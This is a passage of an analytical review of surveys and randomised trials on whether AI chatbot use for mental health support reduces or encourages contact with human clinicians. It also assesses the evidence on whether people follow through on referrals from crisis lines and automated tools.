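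A drop in visits also doesn't show that anyone went without care they needed. Of the 145 people who reported fewer visits, 63 screened positive for moderate to severe depression or anxiety at the time of the survey. Those 63, or 12% of the 511, are the most likely to have disengaged from care, but some of them may still have been seeing a clinician often enough.

The other 127 AI users had never seen a professional, so the question did not apply to them. If AI had delayed their first appointment, this survey could not have detected it.

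### Former clients had already left care

Former clients account for 118 of the 145 people who reported fewer visits. The researchers defined former clients as people who had seen a professional and no longer did. Any former client who was in therapy when they started using AI would naturally answer "less", whatever their reason for stopping. Someone who left therapy before ever using AI had no visits to reduce and should answer "the same". The 34.8% may therefore largely reflect how many former clients were still in treatment when they began using AI, rather than whether AI drew them out of it.

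Suppose 100 people in weekly therapy start talking to an AI in January, and the AI has no effect on how often they see their therapists. By December, 40 have finished treatment on schedule and 60 still go every week. A survey that month would find that all 40 former clients see a professional less often than before, while none of the 60 current clients do.

The same sorting makes the results for current clients look too favorable. A user who began therapy after starting to use AI is now a current client and will answer "more", even if a friend or a GP suggested the therapy. So the 25.6% of current clients who reported more visits are not evidence of bridging either.

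A better survey would ask for the dates of the first AI conversation and the last appointment, and for the reason treatment ended. It would also ask non-users about changes in their visits over a fixed period, such as the past year.

### Heavy users

The result for heavy users is harder to dismiss. About half of them reported fewer visits, compared with a quarter of other users. Ueda and colleagues counted people as heavy users if they used AI for mental health concerns every day, on five or six days a week for at least half an hour, or on three or four days a week for at least an hour.

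Having more former clients among the heavy users could not explain all of this gap. Even if all 83 heavy users had been former clients and had answered as former clients did on average, about 29 would have reported fewer visits, but 42 did. If AI does replace visits, we would expect heavier users to replace more of them.

However, losing a therapist could also turn a casual user into a heavy one. Someone whose insurance stops paying for therapy in March and who starts spending an hour a night with an assistant in April would give the same answers as someone who cancelled therapy because the assistant seemed good enough. Heavy use was also more common among people with suicidal thoughts (adjusted odds ratio 2.4), so heavy users probably had different needs from the rest. With only 83 people, the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 61% because of sampling error alone.

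The direction of cause is just as unclear in Liu's smaller Chinese survey, *An Empirical Study on Emotional Dependence and the Substitution Effect*. Among 84 chatbot users, those who depended more on the chatbot were less willing to consult a psychologist (standardised coefficients between −0.24 and −0.45). Liu interprets this as dependence reducing help-seeking, but people who were never going to see a psychologist might equally have come to depend on a chatbot for that reason. The survey also measured willingness to consult a psychologist, not actual visits.

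### Opinions of human counsellors

If AI use put people off professionals, users might think less of them than non-users do. To test this, Ueda and colleagues asked respondents to rate both human professionals and AI tools on a modified version of the MHSAS. AI users rated AI much more favourably than non-users did, but the two groups rated human counsellors similarly. Respondents as a whole preferred the humans, by 1.7 points on a seven-point scale for a general mental health concern and by 2.0 points for suicidal thoughts. For a general concern, however, heavy users rated AI at 5.56 and human counsellors at 5.29, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

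This pattern suggests that users have come to like AI more without liking counsellors less, but it could also appear if their opinion of counsellors had fallen. AI users were more likely than non-users to have had counselling (their adjusted odds were about twice as high), and people who choose counselling may start with a higher opinion of it. If AI users' opinion had since fallen to the level of non-users, the two groups would still have rated counsellors equally in the survey. The heavy users' rating of counsellors for a general concern also comes from only 56 people, so its margin of error is about ±0.4 points.

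### Users who see professionals as often as others, or more often

*Generative AI chatbot use for mental health support* (Russell and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 30 November 2026) surveyed 1,500 US adults aged 18 to 24. According to a Ukrainian news report, 24 Канал's *Молодь дедалі частіше звертається до ШІ замість психологів* (2026), 34.1% had ever used generative AI for help with psychological problems, and 27% had done so in the past month. Recent users had 2.29 times the adjusted odds of clinically significant depressive symptoms and 1.88 times the odds for anxiety.

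They were also more likely to turn to other people, with reported increases of 50% for friends and 63% for family. If these are increases in odds, like the figures for symptoms, the difference in the share of people is smaller. For example, if half of non-users talk to friends, 50% higher odds would mean that 60% of users do. Either way, this counts against the idea that young people who confide in a chatbot have generally stopped confiding in people. Some substitution is still possible, because distressed people have more to talk about, and these users might have talked to friends even more without the AI.

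The researchers found no such difference in the use of professional help. Recent users consulted psychologists, psychotherapists and psychiatrists no more often than the others, according to Хусаинов (2026), *Треть молодых людей обращались к чат-ботам за психологической поддержкой*, a Russian medical news article. A survey of this size could miss a moderate difference. If a quarter of the young adults had seen a professional, comparing 405 recent users with 1,095 others would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of seven percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

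Among slightly younger people, chatbot use and professional contact were positively linked. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, respondents who had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the past six months had 1.89 times the adjusted odds of having ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice. This shows that many of the young people who use chatbots already have access to a clinician. It is not evidence that using chatbots leads young people to see doctors, because the talk with the physician may have come first.

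KFF, a US health policy organisation, asked more directly whether people followed up with a doctor or other health professional after using AI. Of those who had asked AI about mental health, 58% said they did not, compared with 42% of those who had asked about physical health. The sample for the first figure is small. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* reports that 16% of the 1,343 adults polled, or roughly 215 people, had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year.

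Some of the 58% will have had a question that did not need an appointment, and others could not have got one. Among users under 30 who had asked AI about any kind of health problem, 38% cited trouble accessing care as a major reason for asking, and 29% cited the cost of care.

National totals are even less informative. PBS, reporting on the same poll, suggests that AI tools have not stopped people from seeking medical care, since about eight in ten US adults had consulted a professional for health information in the past year and about three in ten had used AI. But most of those consultations were not about mental health. If AI had stopped a tenth of the people who used it for mental health from consulting any professional, the share of adults who consulted one would have fallen by only 1.6 percentage points.

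### How distress can hide a loss of care

Confounding by need can make a conversation with no effect, or even a harmful one, look helpful. Suppose that among 1,000 distressed people, 50% use AI and 30% see a professional, while among 1,000 others, 10% use AI and 5% see a professional. There are then 600 AI users and 1,400 non-users.

If AI has no effect, 150 of the distressed users and 5 of the other users see a professional, which is 155 out of 600. Among non-users, 150 distressed people and 45 others do, which is 195 out of 1,400. Now suppose that AI cuts users' contact with professionals by a third.

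| | AI users who see a professional | Non-users who see a professional |
|---|---|---|
| AI has no effect | 25.8% | 13.9% |
| AI cuts users' contact by a third | 17.2% | 13.9% |

In the second row, about 52 people have lost contact with a professional because of AI, yet users still see professionals more often than non-users do. A survey that reported only the totals would make it look as if AI leads people into care. AI would have to cut users' contact by 46% for the two groups to see professionals equally often.

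Young adults who used chatbots saw professionals about as often as others did, but they also had more symptoms, so without AI we would expect them to have seen professionals more often. The similar rates could therefore hide a reduction in professional contact. They don't prove one, because the invented figures exaggerate how closely care follows distress, and any statistical adjustment for symptoms would have accounted for part of the difference between the groups.

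The simplest adjustment is to compare people with similar levels of distress. In the example with the one-third cut, 20% of distressed users and 30% of distressed non-users see a professional, so the harm becomes visible. But this works only if everyone in the distressed group is equally distressed. Suppose half of them are severely distressed, and 80% of that half use AI and 45% see a professional. Of the moderately distressed half, 20% use AI and 15% see a professional. Overall, half of the distressed still use AI and 30% still see a professional. If AI had no effect, 39% of distressed users and 21% of distressed non-users would now see a professional. With the one-third cut, the figure for users would fall to 26%, which is still above the 21% for non-users, so the comparison would again hide the harm.

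This error can be large when a study relies on a yes-or-no result from a short questionnaire. Ueda and colleagues used four questions and a single cut-off to identify depression and anxiety, which is reasonable for a five-minute survey but too coarse to make users and non-users comparable.

A single survey, however detailed, measures symptoms after people have started using AI. If the AI has made someone feel better, researchers will compare that person with non-users who were never as ill. Researchers need to know how distressed people were before they started using AI, then follow them over time and adjust for need as it changes.

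### What these surveys can be used for

Surveys can track how many people use AI for support if the question and the population stay the same, but at the moment both vary a great deal. Ueda and colleagues found that 35% of their panel used AI for mental health in a typical week. KFF found that less than half that share of US adults had done so even once in the past year. The panel was younger, which explains part of the gap, and people who take online surveys for money may also use AI more than most.

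Reports of rapid growth need the same caution. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* compares rates of use of 40% among first-year applied psychology students and 5% in a survey of US students in early 2024. Use has very probably grown, but psychology students are not a fair comparison with students in general. The same paper cites a review in which estimates of the share of AI users who use it for mental health ranged from 3% to 70%.

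Large surveys can also find groups that are too rare for a small study to recruit by chance. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, found that 662 of 24,132 students in England had used general-purpose AI for mental health support in the past year. Of those 662, 52 had used no other form of support. Researchers could ask these 52 whether they would have gone to anyone else without AI, and ask the 63% of AI users who wanted more support where AI and human help together still fall short.

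Heavy AI users who are still in treatment are the obvious people to follow up from the survey by Ueda and colleagues, because a study could record whether they stay. It could also follow the 66 AI users who had seen a professional at some point but had no close friend to confide in. Of these, 24 reported fewer visits and 3 reported more. These numbers are too small to support a conclusion, but if these people do leave care, there may be nobody else to notice.

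## What have trials of repeated AI conversations found?

The US survey could not show whether heavy AI users had left their therapists because of the AI or turned to the AI after losing a therapist. Random assignment can help answer that question. Several teams have run experiments in which people talked to an AI for periods ranging from five minutes to twelve weeks. The teams measured whom participants would like to confide in, how attached they became and how they felt.

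### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

Shi and colleagues ran the same experiment twice, first with GPT-4o and then with Claude Opus 4.6. Participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month, which could be a happy one, and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. They then texted with one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their preference. The AI and the human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. Afterwards, the 944 people in the analysis chose whether to talk to an AI or a human stranger the next time they had such an experience. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

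It is tempting to conclude that the AI won people over, but the answers from before the chat suggest something else.

| Talked to | Chose AI before the chat | Chose AI for next time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 points |
| A stranger (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 points |

The final gap was 24.6 points, of which 5.5 were there at the start. Most of the rest arose because people who talked to a stranger became more willing to talk to one again. So path dependence mainly favoured humans. We can't be sure of this, because the wording of the two questions differed slightly and no group went without a conversation. If preference for AI would have dropped by several points without any conversation, the AI chat had a larger effect than it appears from the table.

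Participants who talked to a stranger rated humans as less judgemental than they had expected, by 1.23 points on a seven-point scale, although those who had asked for a human got less emotional support than they had hoped for. Participants who talked to an AI rated it as more supportive than they had expected, by 1.07 points, but only those who had wanted an AI enjoyed the conversation more than people who talked to a stranger did. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the participant had wanted an AI.

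### Twenty-eight days of ChatGPT

Participants in those experiments chose straight after a single chat, so their preferences might have faded by the next day. To study a longer period, Shi and colleagues analysed a trial conducted with OpenAI in which 981 people used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. One group got personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for. Another got non-personal topics, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and a third talked about whatever they liked. At the start and the end, participants ticked whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues.

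| Topics | Chose AI, start → end | Change | Chose a human, start → end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | +11.6 | 82.6% → 72.3% | −10.3 |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | +9.5 | 80.5% → 75.1% | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | −1.2 | 83.1% → 81.6% | −1.5 |

Personal topics raised preference for AI by 12.8 percentage points and lowered preference for a human by 8.8, compared with non-personal topics. The published test results imply margins of error of roughly ±8 and ±7 points, so both effects are probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

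At the start, 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group chose AI. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap between randomised groups of about 330 people. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained, so uneven losses may have contributed. If the gap was due to chance, the personal group should have moved back towards the other groups, and the 12.8 points understate the effect. They overstate it if the personal group contained more people who were already becoming more inclined to choose AI. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preference and still found that the odds of choosing AI were about three times as high after personal topics as after non-personal ones, but this adjustment can't correct for differences they didn't measure.

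Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial shows the effect of the conversation topic, not of having an AI to talk to. The non-personal group's answers barely changed, which suggests there was no general drift towards AI that month.

Participants could also tick more than one answer. At the end, the shares of the personal group that chose AI and a human added up to 115.5%, so at least 15% must have ticked both. Another option was "no preference". Someone who first preferred a human and later had no preference would count as having moved away from humans, though they might confide in a friend as readily as before.

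The group that chose its own topics is the closest to ordinary use. Only 9.6% of its conversations were mainly emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group, yet its preference for AI rose almost as much. This fits the idea that people can come to confide in an AI without intending to. Across the whole trial, participants who shared more problems, and those whose AI validated their feelings more often or offered more support resources, were more likely to choose AI at the end. The trial did not randomise any of these behaviours, and an AI tends to offer resources to people who are struggling, so this finding is not evidence that referrals discourage people from seeking human help.

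### Did the ChatGPT users see less of other people?

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported other results from the same trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on the AI, and problematic use (compulsive use with harmful consequences).

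Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because nobody in the trial went without AI. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose friends were away that month would have had more time for ChatGPT and more reason to feel lonely.

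The randomised comparison of topics is more informative. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own (a coefficient of 0.03, with loneliness scored from 1 to 4), but they were less emotionally dependent on the AI and had less problematic use. Their preference moved furthest towards AI, but they were not the most dependent on it. Preferring an AI for some conversations seems to be different from depending on it, and a study that measured only one could easily mislead.

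Fang and colleagues also randomised whether people typed or spoke to ChatGPT. At average levels of use, people who spoke were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but these advantages disappeared among heavier users. In the text version, about 23% of ChatGPT's messages reminded the user of the value of human connections. Preferences moved towards AI despite such reminders, though the shift might have been larger without them.

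Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required five, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to an AI for an hour every night. Fang and colleagues add that four weeks may be too short to reveal long-term effects, and that results could differ for products with weaker safeguards than ChatGPT's.

### Warmer and colder versions of the same AI

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the AI's manner as well as the topic. The researchers were from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They studied "relationship-seeking" behaviour, which includes expressing emotions, claiming to have had human experiences and showing a personal interest in the user.

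As a language model works out a reply, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers took thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one formal, and used them to train another list of numbers called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations partway through the model makes its replies warmer, and subtracting it makes them colder:

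h′ = h + λv

Here h is the original activations, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. Each participant talked to a version of Llama 3.1 steered at one of five doses between −1 and +1. Kirk and colleagues used steering rather than instructing the model to be warm or cold because users can override such an instruction. In simulated tests, requests to change style hardly affected the steered model. The typical model released in 2025 behaved like the steered model at a dose of about 0.28, which is mildly relationship-seeking.

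The 3,534 UK participants each took part in one of two studies. In one, 2,028 people were asked to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later. Within each study, the researchers randomised the dose, the topics (emotional or political) and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. They did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than comparisons within each one.

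After repeated conversations, the warmer versions (positive doses) produced more attachment than the colder ones (negative doses), and emotional topics produced more attachment than political ones. The table gives the differences in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warmer versus colder AI | Emotional versus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
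| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Participants with the warmer versions were also 6.0 points sadder when each week's conversations ended. Attachment was highest at a moderate dose, not the maximum. People found the warmer AI more engaging than the colder one by 11 points in the first session, but by only 4 in the twentieth. More than half of that change came from the colder AI becoming more engaging, but the warmer AI also became slightly less engaging, even as sadness at parting grew. Kirk and colleagues see this as a possible early sign of dependence, in which people want something more while liking it less. About 23% of participants showed this pattern, but that figure includes anyone whose liking fell and whose sadness at parting rose, even if their daily lives were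 unaffected.

The reliance score is hard to interpret in a study of help-seeking because it combines wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and having used its information or acted on its advice. A participant who saw a GP because the AI suggested it would score as more reliant. Participants also get more advice to act on when discussing emotional topics than when debating UK policy, which could account for part of the 8.6 points.

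The warmer versions had no detectable effect on psychosocial health. The effect was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) on emotional health and 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) on social health, which covers loneliness and social connectedness. The warmer AI therefore made people more interested in AI companionship without measurably reducing their social connections within a month.

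Participants who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed political topics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, equivalent to a drop from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. The emotional group's emotional health was about the same as that of people who had only one session, while the political group's was better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may have taken time from something more useful rather than directly causing harm.

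### Comparisons with a waiting list and with ordinary AI use

Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues' trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (JAMA Network Open, April 2026), included a group that went without the AI throughout, unlike the 28-day ChatGPT trial and Kirk and colleagues' studies. The researchers randomised 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks with an AI platform called Kai, 12 weeks of group therapy with psychologists, or a waiting list. Kai works through messaging apps and combines conversation with exercises from several kinds of therapy.

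After 12 weeks, anxiety had fallen 2.15 points more with Kai than on the waiting list, on a scale from 0 to 21, and depression had fallen 1.99 points more, on a scale from 0 to 27. Kai also reduced anxiety by 2.17 points more than group therapy did, but HCPLive reports that depression did not differ between these two groups after adjustment. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress were similar in all three groups. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Kai's advantage in well-being and life satisfaction remained three months later, though many students had stopped responding by then.

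Group therapy did no better than the waiting list for anxiety, which makes the comparison with therapy less impressive. The therapy was also one 90-minute group session a week, which differs from individual therapy. Shoshani is chief psychologist at the company behind Kai. The students reported their own symptoms, and they did so during what Shoshani called a prolonged period of national stress.

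Students who used Kai became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. Dolan mentions this only briefly, but it is the most important result for later help-seeking. The students may have been using Kai in place of therapy, but many of them felt better and may have needed therapy less. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by reporting what share of each group was still distressed and did not intend to seek therapy.

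In a smaller study, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) followed 149 people for five weeks in 2024. They asked 89 of them to spend at least ten minutes a day on social and emotional conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi. The other 60 used the internet and AI as they normally would. The researchers balanced the two groups for gender, previous AI use and mental health conditions.

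At the end, 32.6% of the active users (about 29 people) agreed that AI was a primary source of mental health and emotional support for them, compared with 8.3% of the others (about 5). We would expect some difference, since the researchers had asked the active users to talk to an AI about their troubles every day. One participant gave a reason that sounds like substitution, that there was "no need to make appointments", but we don't know whether this person would otherwise have made any.

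Active users also became more attached to their AI and more comfortable discussing stress, health and personal struggles with it. They did not report more dependence on AI than the other group, and few people in either group said AI had reduced their time with friends and family. Active users' liking for other people's company rose by 5.4%, though the difference from the other group could be due to chance. Some said the AI's suggestions had helped them get along better with others, which would be a step towards bridging if it made them more willing to ask for help.

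### Did anyone see a clinician?

None of these trials reports professional contact as an outcome. Some measured something close to it.

| Trial | Closest measure to later help-seeking | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, short experiments | Choice between an AI and a stranger for next time | Whom people actually talked to next |
| 28-day ChatGPT trial | Choice of an AI or a human for personal issues; contact with family and friends | Any separate answer about clinicians |
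| Kirk and colleagues | Intention to seek AI companionship; social connectedness | Intentions to seek human help, and visits |
| Shoshani and colleagues | Intention to seek traditional therapy | Whether students started therapy |
| Chandra and colleagues | Whether AI was a primary source of support | Whether participants had or sought a clinician |

Medical Dialogues' *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* notes that the 12-week trial did not fully assess healthcare use. Some students saw psychologists during the trial, but as their assigned treatment. Fang and colleagues checked ChatGPT's messages for advice against seeking professional help but did not report whether participants sought any. A few questions about recent visits, like those in the Actual Help-Seeking Questionnaire, would have added perhaps two minutes to the final survey.

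### Does preferring AI mean avoiding clinicians?

The trials don't directly support any of the several further steps needed to get from the claim that AI moves people "away from humans" to the conclusion that it also keeps them from treatment.

One inference is from stated preferences to behaviour, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge they did not track. The Swiss and German studies of help-seeking intentions show that intentions can be a weak predictor of behaviour, even when people are asked specifically about professional help.

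Findings about choosing humans in general also may not apply to clinicians. In the short experiments, the human was an anonymous stranger. In the 28-day trial, participants were asked about venting and personal issues, and "human" could mean a sister, a colleague, someone on a forum or a therapist. Most people don't take a bad day at work to a psychologist. If everyone who stopped choosing a human had previously vented to friends, people would seek less informal help, but clinic visits might not change.

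*A brief therapeutic conversation with AI*, a preprint describing two experiments with 1,175 people, covers therapy more directly. Discussing a personal challenge with GPT-4 Turbo lowered participants' intentions to seek human therapy exclusively. Such intentions can fall even when more people want a therapist. Suppose that before the conversation 60 people in 100 want only a therapist and 10 want both a therapist and an AI, and that afterwards 40 want only a therapist and 35 want both. Exclusive intentions have fallen by 20 points, but the number who want a therapist has risen from 70 to 75. A shift like this could also explain why another experiment, reported by INSEAD Knowledge, found that a short chat with an AI made people more interested in traditional therapy.

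The choice of participants also limits what these trials can show. Most paid volunteers from online panels, and only Shoshani and colleagues enrolled only people in distress. People who don't currently need a clinician have no visit to cancel, so their preferences could shift a great deal without affecting care, while a smaller shift among people with untreated depression could matter much more. Participants also talked to an AI because researchers asked them to, often on set topics, whereas real users usually start when something is wrong.

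Follow-up was also short. Shi and colleagues asked about preferences right after the chat or at the end of the 28 days of daily conversations with ChatGPT. In Kirk and colleagues' single-session study, neither a warmer AI nor emotional topics had a detectable effect on interest in AI companionship a month later. That study compared kinds of AI conversation, not AI with humans, but it suggests the effect of one chat may not last.

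The trial was probably too small to detect an effect on clinic visits, even if the researchers had recorded them. Suppose that the 8.8 in 100 people who stopped choosing a human because of personal topics also stopped seeing clinicians, and that 10% of them would otherwise have seen one within six months. The overall share seeing a clinician would fall from 10% to 9.1%. A trial would need about 17,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that fall. With about 330 in each group, it could reliably detect only a fall to about 4% or lower.

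The best reason to take the shift seriously is that it has appeared repeatedly under random assignment, including among people who didn't ask for an AI. In the short experiments, people who had wanted a human were more likely to choose an AI next time if they had been given an AI than if they had been given a human. Emotional conversations with a different model made Kirk and colleagues' participants more interested in AI companionship. In the one trial that recruited distressed people and asked about therapy, intentions to seek it fell. Each result has another possible explanation, but these explanations differ from trial to trial, so they are unlikely to account for all the results. An effect too small for any of these trials to detect could still affect many people. If the share of users who see a clinician fell by 0.9 percentage points, about 9,000 fewer people per million users would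 see one.

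## Do people follow a recommendation to seek human help?

An assistant could offset a fall like that by sending some users to a clinician. Assistants often suggest human help when someone sounds distressed, but the suggestion leads to bridging only if it changes what the person does.

### From message to appointment

To act on a referral, a user has to see the message, read it, open the link, contact the service and keep the appointment. Some users drop out at each step. In the invented example below, an assistant sends 1,000 distressed users a message with a link to a local clinic.

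| Step | Share of those who took the previous step | Users remaining |
|---|---|---|
| See the message | 90% | 900 |
| Read it | 60% | 540 |
| Open the link | 20% | 108 |
| Contact the clinic | 25% | 27 |
| Keep the appointment | 67% | 18 |

A safety evaluator would credit all 1,000 replies with a referral. The company would log 108 clicks, and the clinic would see 18 people.

Clicks are also a poor guide to whether a new design is better. Suppose a larger button doubles the clicks from 108 to 216. If the extra 108 people are as determined as the first 108, the clinic sees 36 people in total. If most of the extra people are only curious, so that three of them make contact and two turn up, the clinic sees 20 in total.

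The 18 kept appointments don't measure the message's effect, because some of those people would have gone without it, and other users may have read it, ignored the link and rung their own GP. To find the effect, researchers need a comparison group and a measure of contact with any professional. Detecting a rise from 1.8% to 2.7% with an 80% chance of success would also take about 4,300 users in each group, which may be why most studies stop at an earlier step.

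A service can also lose people before it makes a referral. *Identifying at-risk individuals for diseases of despair through integration of clinical practice* describes a service that invited 2,868 callers to answer screening questions, and 1,047 agreed. The answers of 98 callers suggested a risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and staff made suicide-related referrals for 48. An AI assistant can skip the invitation because the user is already describing the problem, but the user may still decline a referral.

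### Referrals from crisis lines

The longest record of what people do after a referral comes from telephone crisis lines. Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2012), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, interviewed 654 adults who had called the US crisis line in 2006 or 2007 and received a referral from the counsellor. When they called, 376 were suicidal and 278 were in some other crisis. About two weeks after the call, 41.9% had followed through on the referral.

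Callers were much more likely to go when the counsellor directed them to a current or former mental health provider (66.7%) than to a new one (15.8%).

Of the 403 callers referred to mental health care, 35% used the service the counsellor named and another 17% used one the counsellor had not suggested, so about half got some care. A researcher who checked only the named services would have missed about a third of the people who got care.

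Use of mental health services after the call differed most by whether people were already in treatment. Of those who were, 76.7% used a service, compared with 26.1% of those who were not. The referral probably doesn't explain most of this gap, since patients with a standing appointment are likely to keep it whether or not they call a crisis line. The 26.1% is closer to a measure of bridging, but people who call a crisis line are already looking for help, and without a comparison group we can't tell how many would have found it themselves.

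Callers with insurance also used services more often. Among callers who were not suicidal, 59.6% of the insured and 35.6% of the uninsured used a service. The difference among suicidal callers was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. More than half of those who didn't go thought that the problem would pass or that they could handle it without treatment, much as in the household surveys. Cost was not the main reason people gave.

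Two weeks is a short time to get an appointment, so some callers may have gone later. On the other hand, Gould and colleagues interviewed only 52.5% of the callers known to be eligible, and people who agree to an interview may be more inclined to follow advice.

Follow-through can be much higher when the crisis line and the clinics belong to the same health system. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) describes a study by Britton and colleagues that linked calls to the Veterans Crisis Line with medical records for 13,444 people. Within seven days of a referral, 91% of callers who had recently used veterans' health care had attended in person, compared with 71% of other callers. These figures don't depend on anyone's memory, but the study had no comparison group, and some of the visits may have had nothing to do with the call.

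That study is unusual. Hoffberg and colleagues judged about 80% of the 33 crisis line studies they reviewed to be at high risk of bias, partly because many left out the callers at greatest risk. The results may also overstate how often AI users would follow a recommendation to seek human help, because people who call a crisis line have already decided to talk to a person, while many chatbot users are putting that decision off.

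### Answering the user's objection

There is much less research on referrals from software. The 2026 review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found 24 studies, three of which tested messages sent to people whose online posts or answers suggested they were at risk.

The closest thing to a trial of a chatbot's referral took place on Koko, an app where users post about their troubles and other users reply. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) studied 1,580 people whose posts software had classified as signs of a crisis, with human moderators checking the doubtful cases. All of them saw a list of crisis services. The control group then carried on using the app. In the other group, a bot asked how likely they were to try the services, and anyone who didn't answer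 "very likely" got a menu of possible reasons. Choosing a reason brought up a short reply, such as telling a user who feared that the police would come that this happens in less than 1% of cases.

Some hours later, the bot asked participants whether they had tried any of the services. Of those who answered, 48.9% of the intervention group and 39.8% of the control group said yes. But only 41.3% of participants answered. If everyone who didn't answer had tried none of the services, the rates would be 20.5% and 16.1%.

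The answers may not be reliable. Among people who had told the bot that they were not in crisis and that the software had misread their post, 40.7% of those who later answered said they had used a crisis service. The researchers suggest that some had been hiding a real crisis. Another possibility is that people gave the answer they thought was expected, because the bot asking the question had also recommended the services. This social desirability bias alone could have produced the difference between the groups.

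A Dutch trial used a similar idea but recorded clicks instead of relying on reports. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited visitors who had taken an anonymous self-test on the website of 113, the national helpline. They randomised 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and had not said they were very likely to contact the helpline. Everyone chose a reason for their reluctance. One group then read general advice, while the other read a message about their chosen reason, with quotations from a past help-seeker and from counsellors. At the end, participants could click a button for the helpline or one to exit.

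Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those given the tailored message and 35.7% of those given the general advice chose the helpline. In their trial protocol, van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2023) had planned for a rise of ten percentage points, based on the Koko result. The margin of error for the difference runs from a fall of about nine points to a rise of about four, so a benefit as large as Koko's is unlikely.

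The two trials' results may differ because a click is a better measure than a self-report. They may also differ because the questions about using services, rather than the tailored reply, change people's behaviour. On Koko, only the intervention group had to think about whether they would use the services and why not, and Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that the question about likelihood may itself have changed behaviour. In the Dutch trial, both groups answered questions about likelihood and reasons, and only the reply differed. Researchers could test this explanation by giving one group the list of services alone, another the list and the questions, and a third the list, the questions and the tailored reply.

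The layout of the page may matter more than either. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the Dutch self-test go on to the helpline's contact page. In the trial, about a third of those who finished chose the helpline, even though the researchers had excluded the visitors keenest to call. The two-button ending could explain the higher rate, but it could also be higher because participants had volunteered for a study.

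### High engagement, no calls

ResourceBot, a scripted phone tool based on the Koko intervention, shows that people can engage with a support tool without contacting the help it recommends. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, by Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), reports a two-week test with 74 US adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. Participants answered up to six short surveys a day, and the tool appeared when someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

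The tool appeared 221 times to 36 people, who opened it and submitted a response 192 times. In 100 of these responses they said whether they would rather call or text a service, and in 40 they said they were somewhat or very likely to use one. An hour after each response, a follow-up survey asked whether they had used a service. Participants completed 165 of these surveys and reported no use.

Participants' most common reasons for not seeking human help were that they didn't think it would help (46%) and that they had handled things on their own (42%). Fewer cited the time and effort (20%) or said they had felt better without it (15%). Participants could give more than one reason.

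In a separate survey each evening, participants reported any use of crisis resources that day. Three people reported one use each. One had called a crisis line, one had gone to group therapy and one couldn't remember what the resource was. They rated the help at 0, 4 and 5 out of 5. These reports don't show that ResourceBot prompted any of the three.

The study was small and had no control group. Only 35 people responded to the tool, so a true rate of use of up to about 8% could have produced no uses. The threshold was also low, and about half the responses followed an intent rating of 4 or less, when a crisis line may not have been what the person needed.

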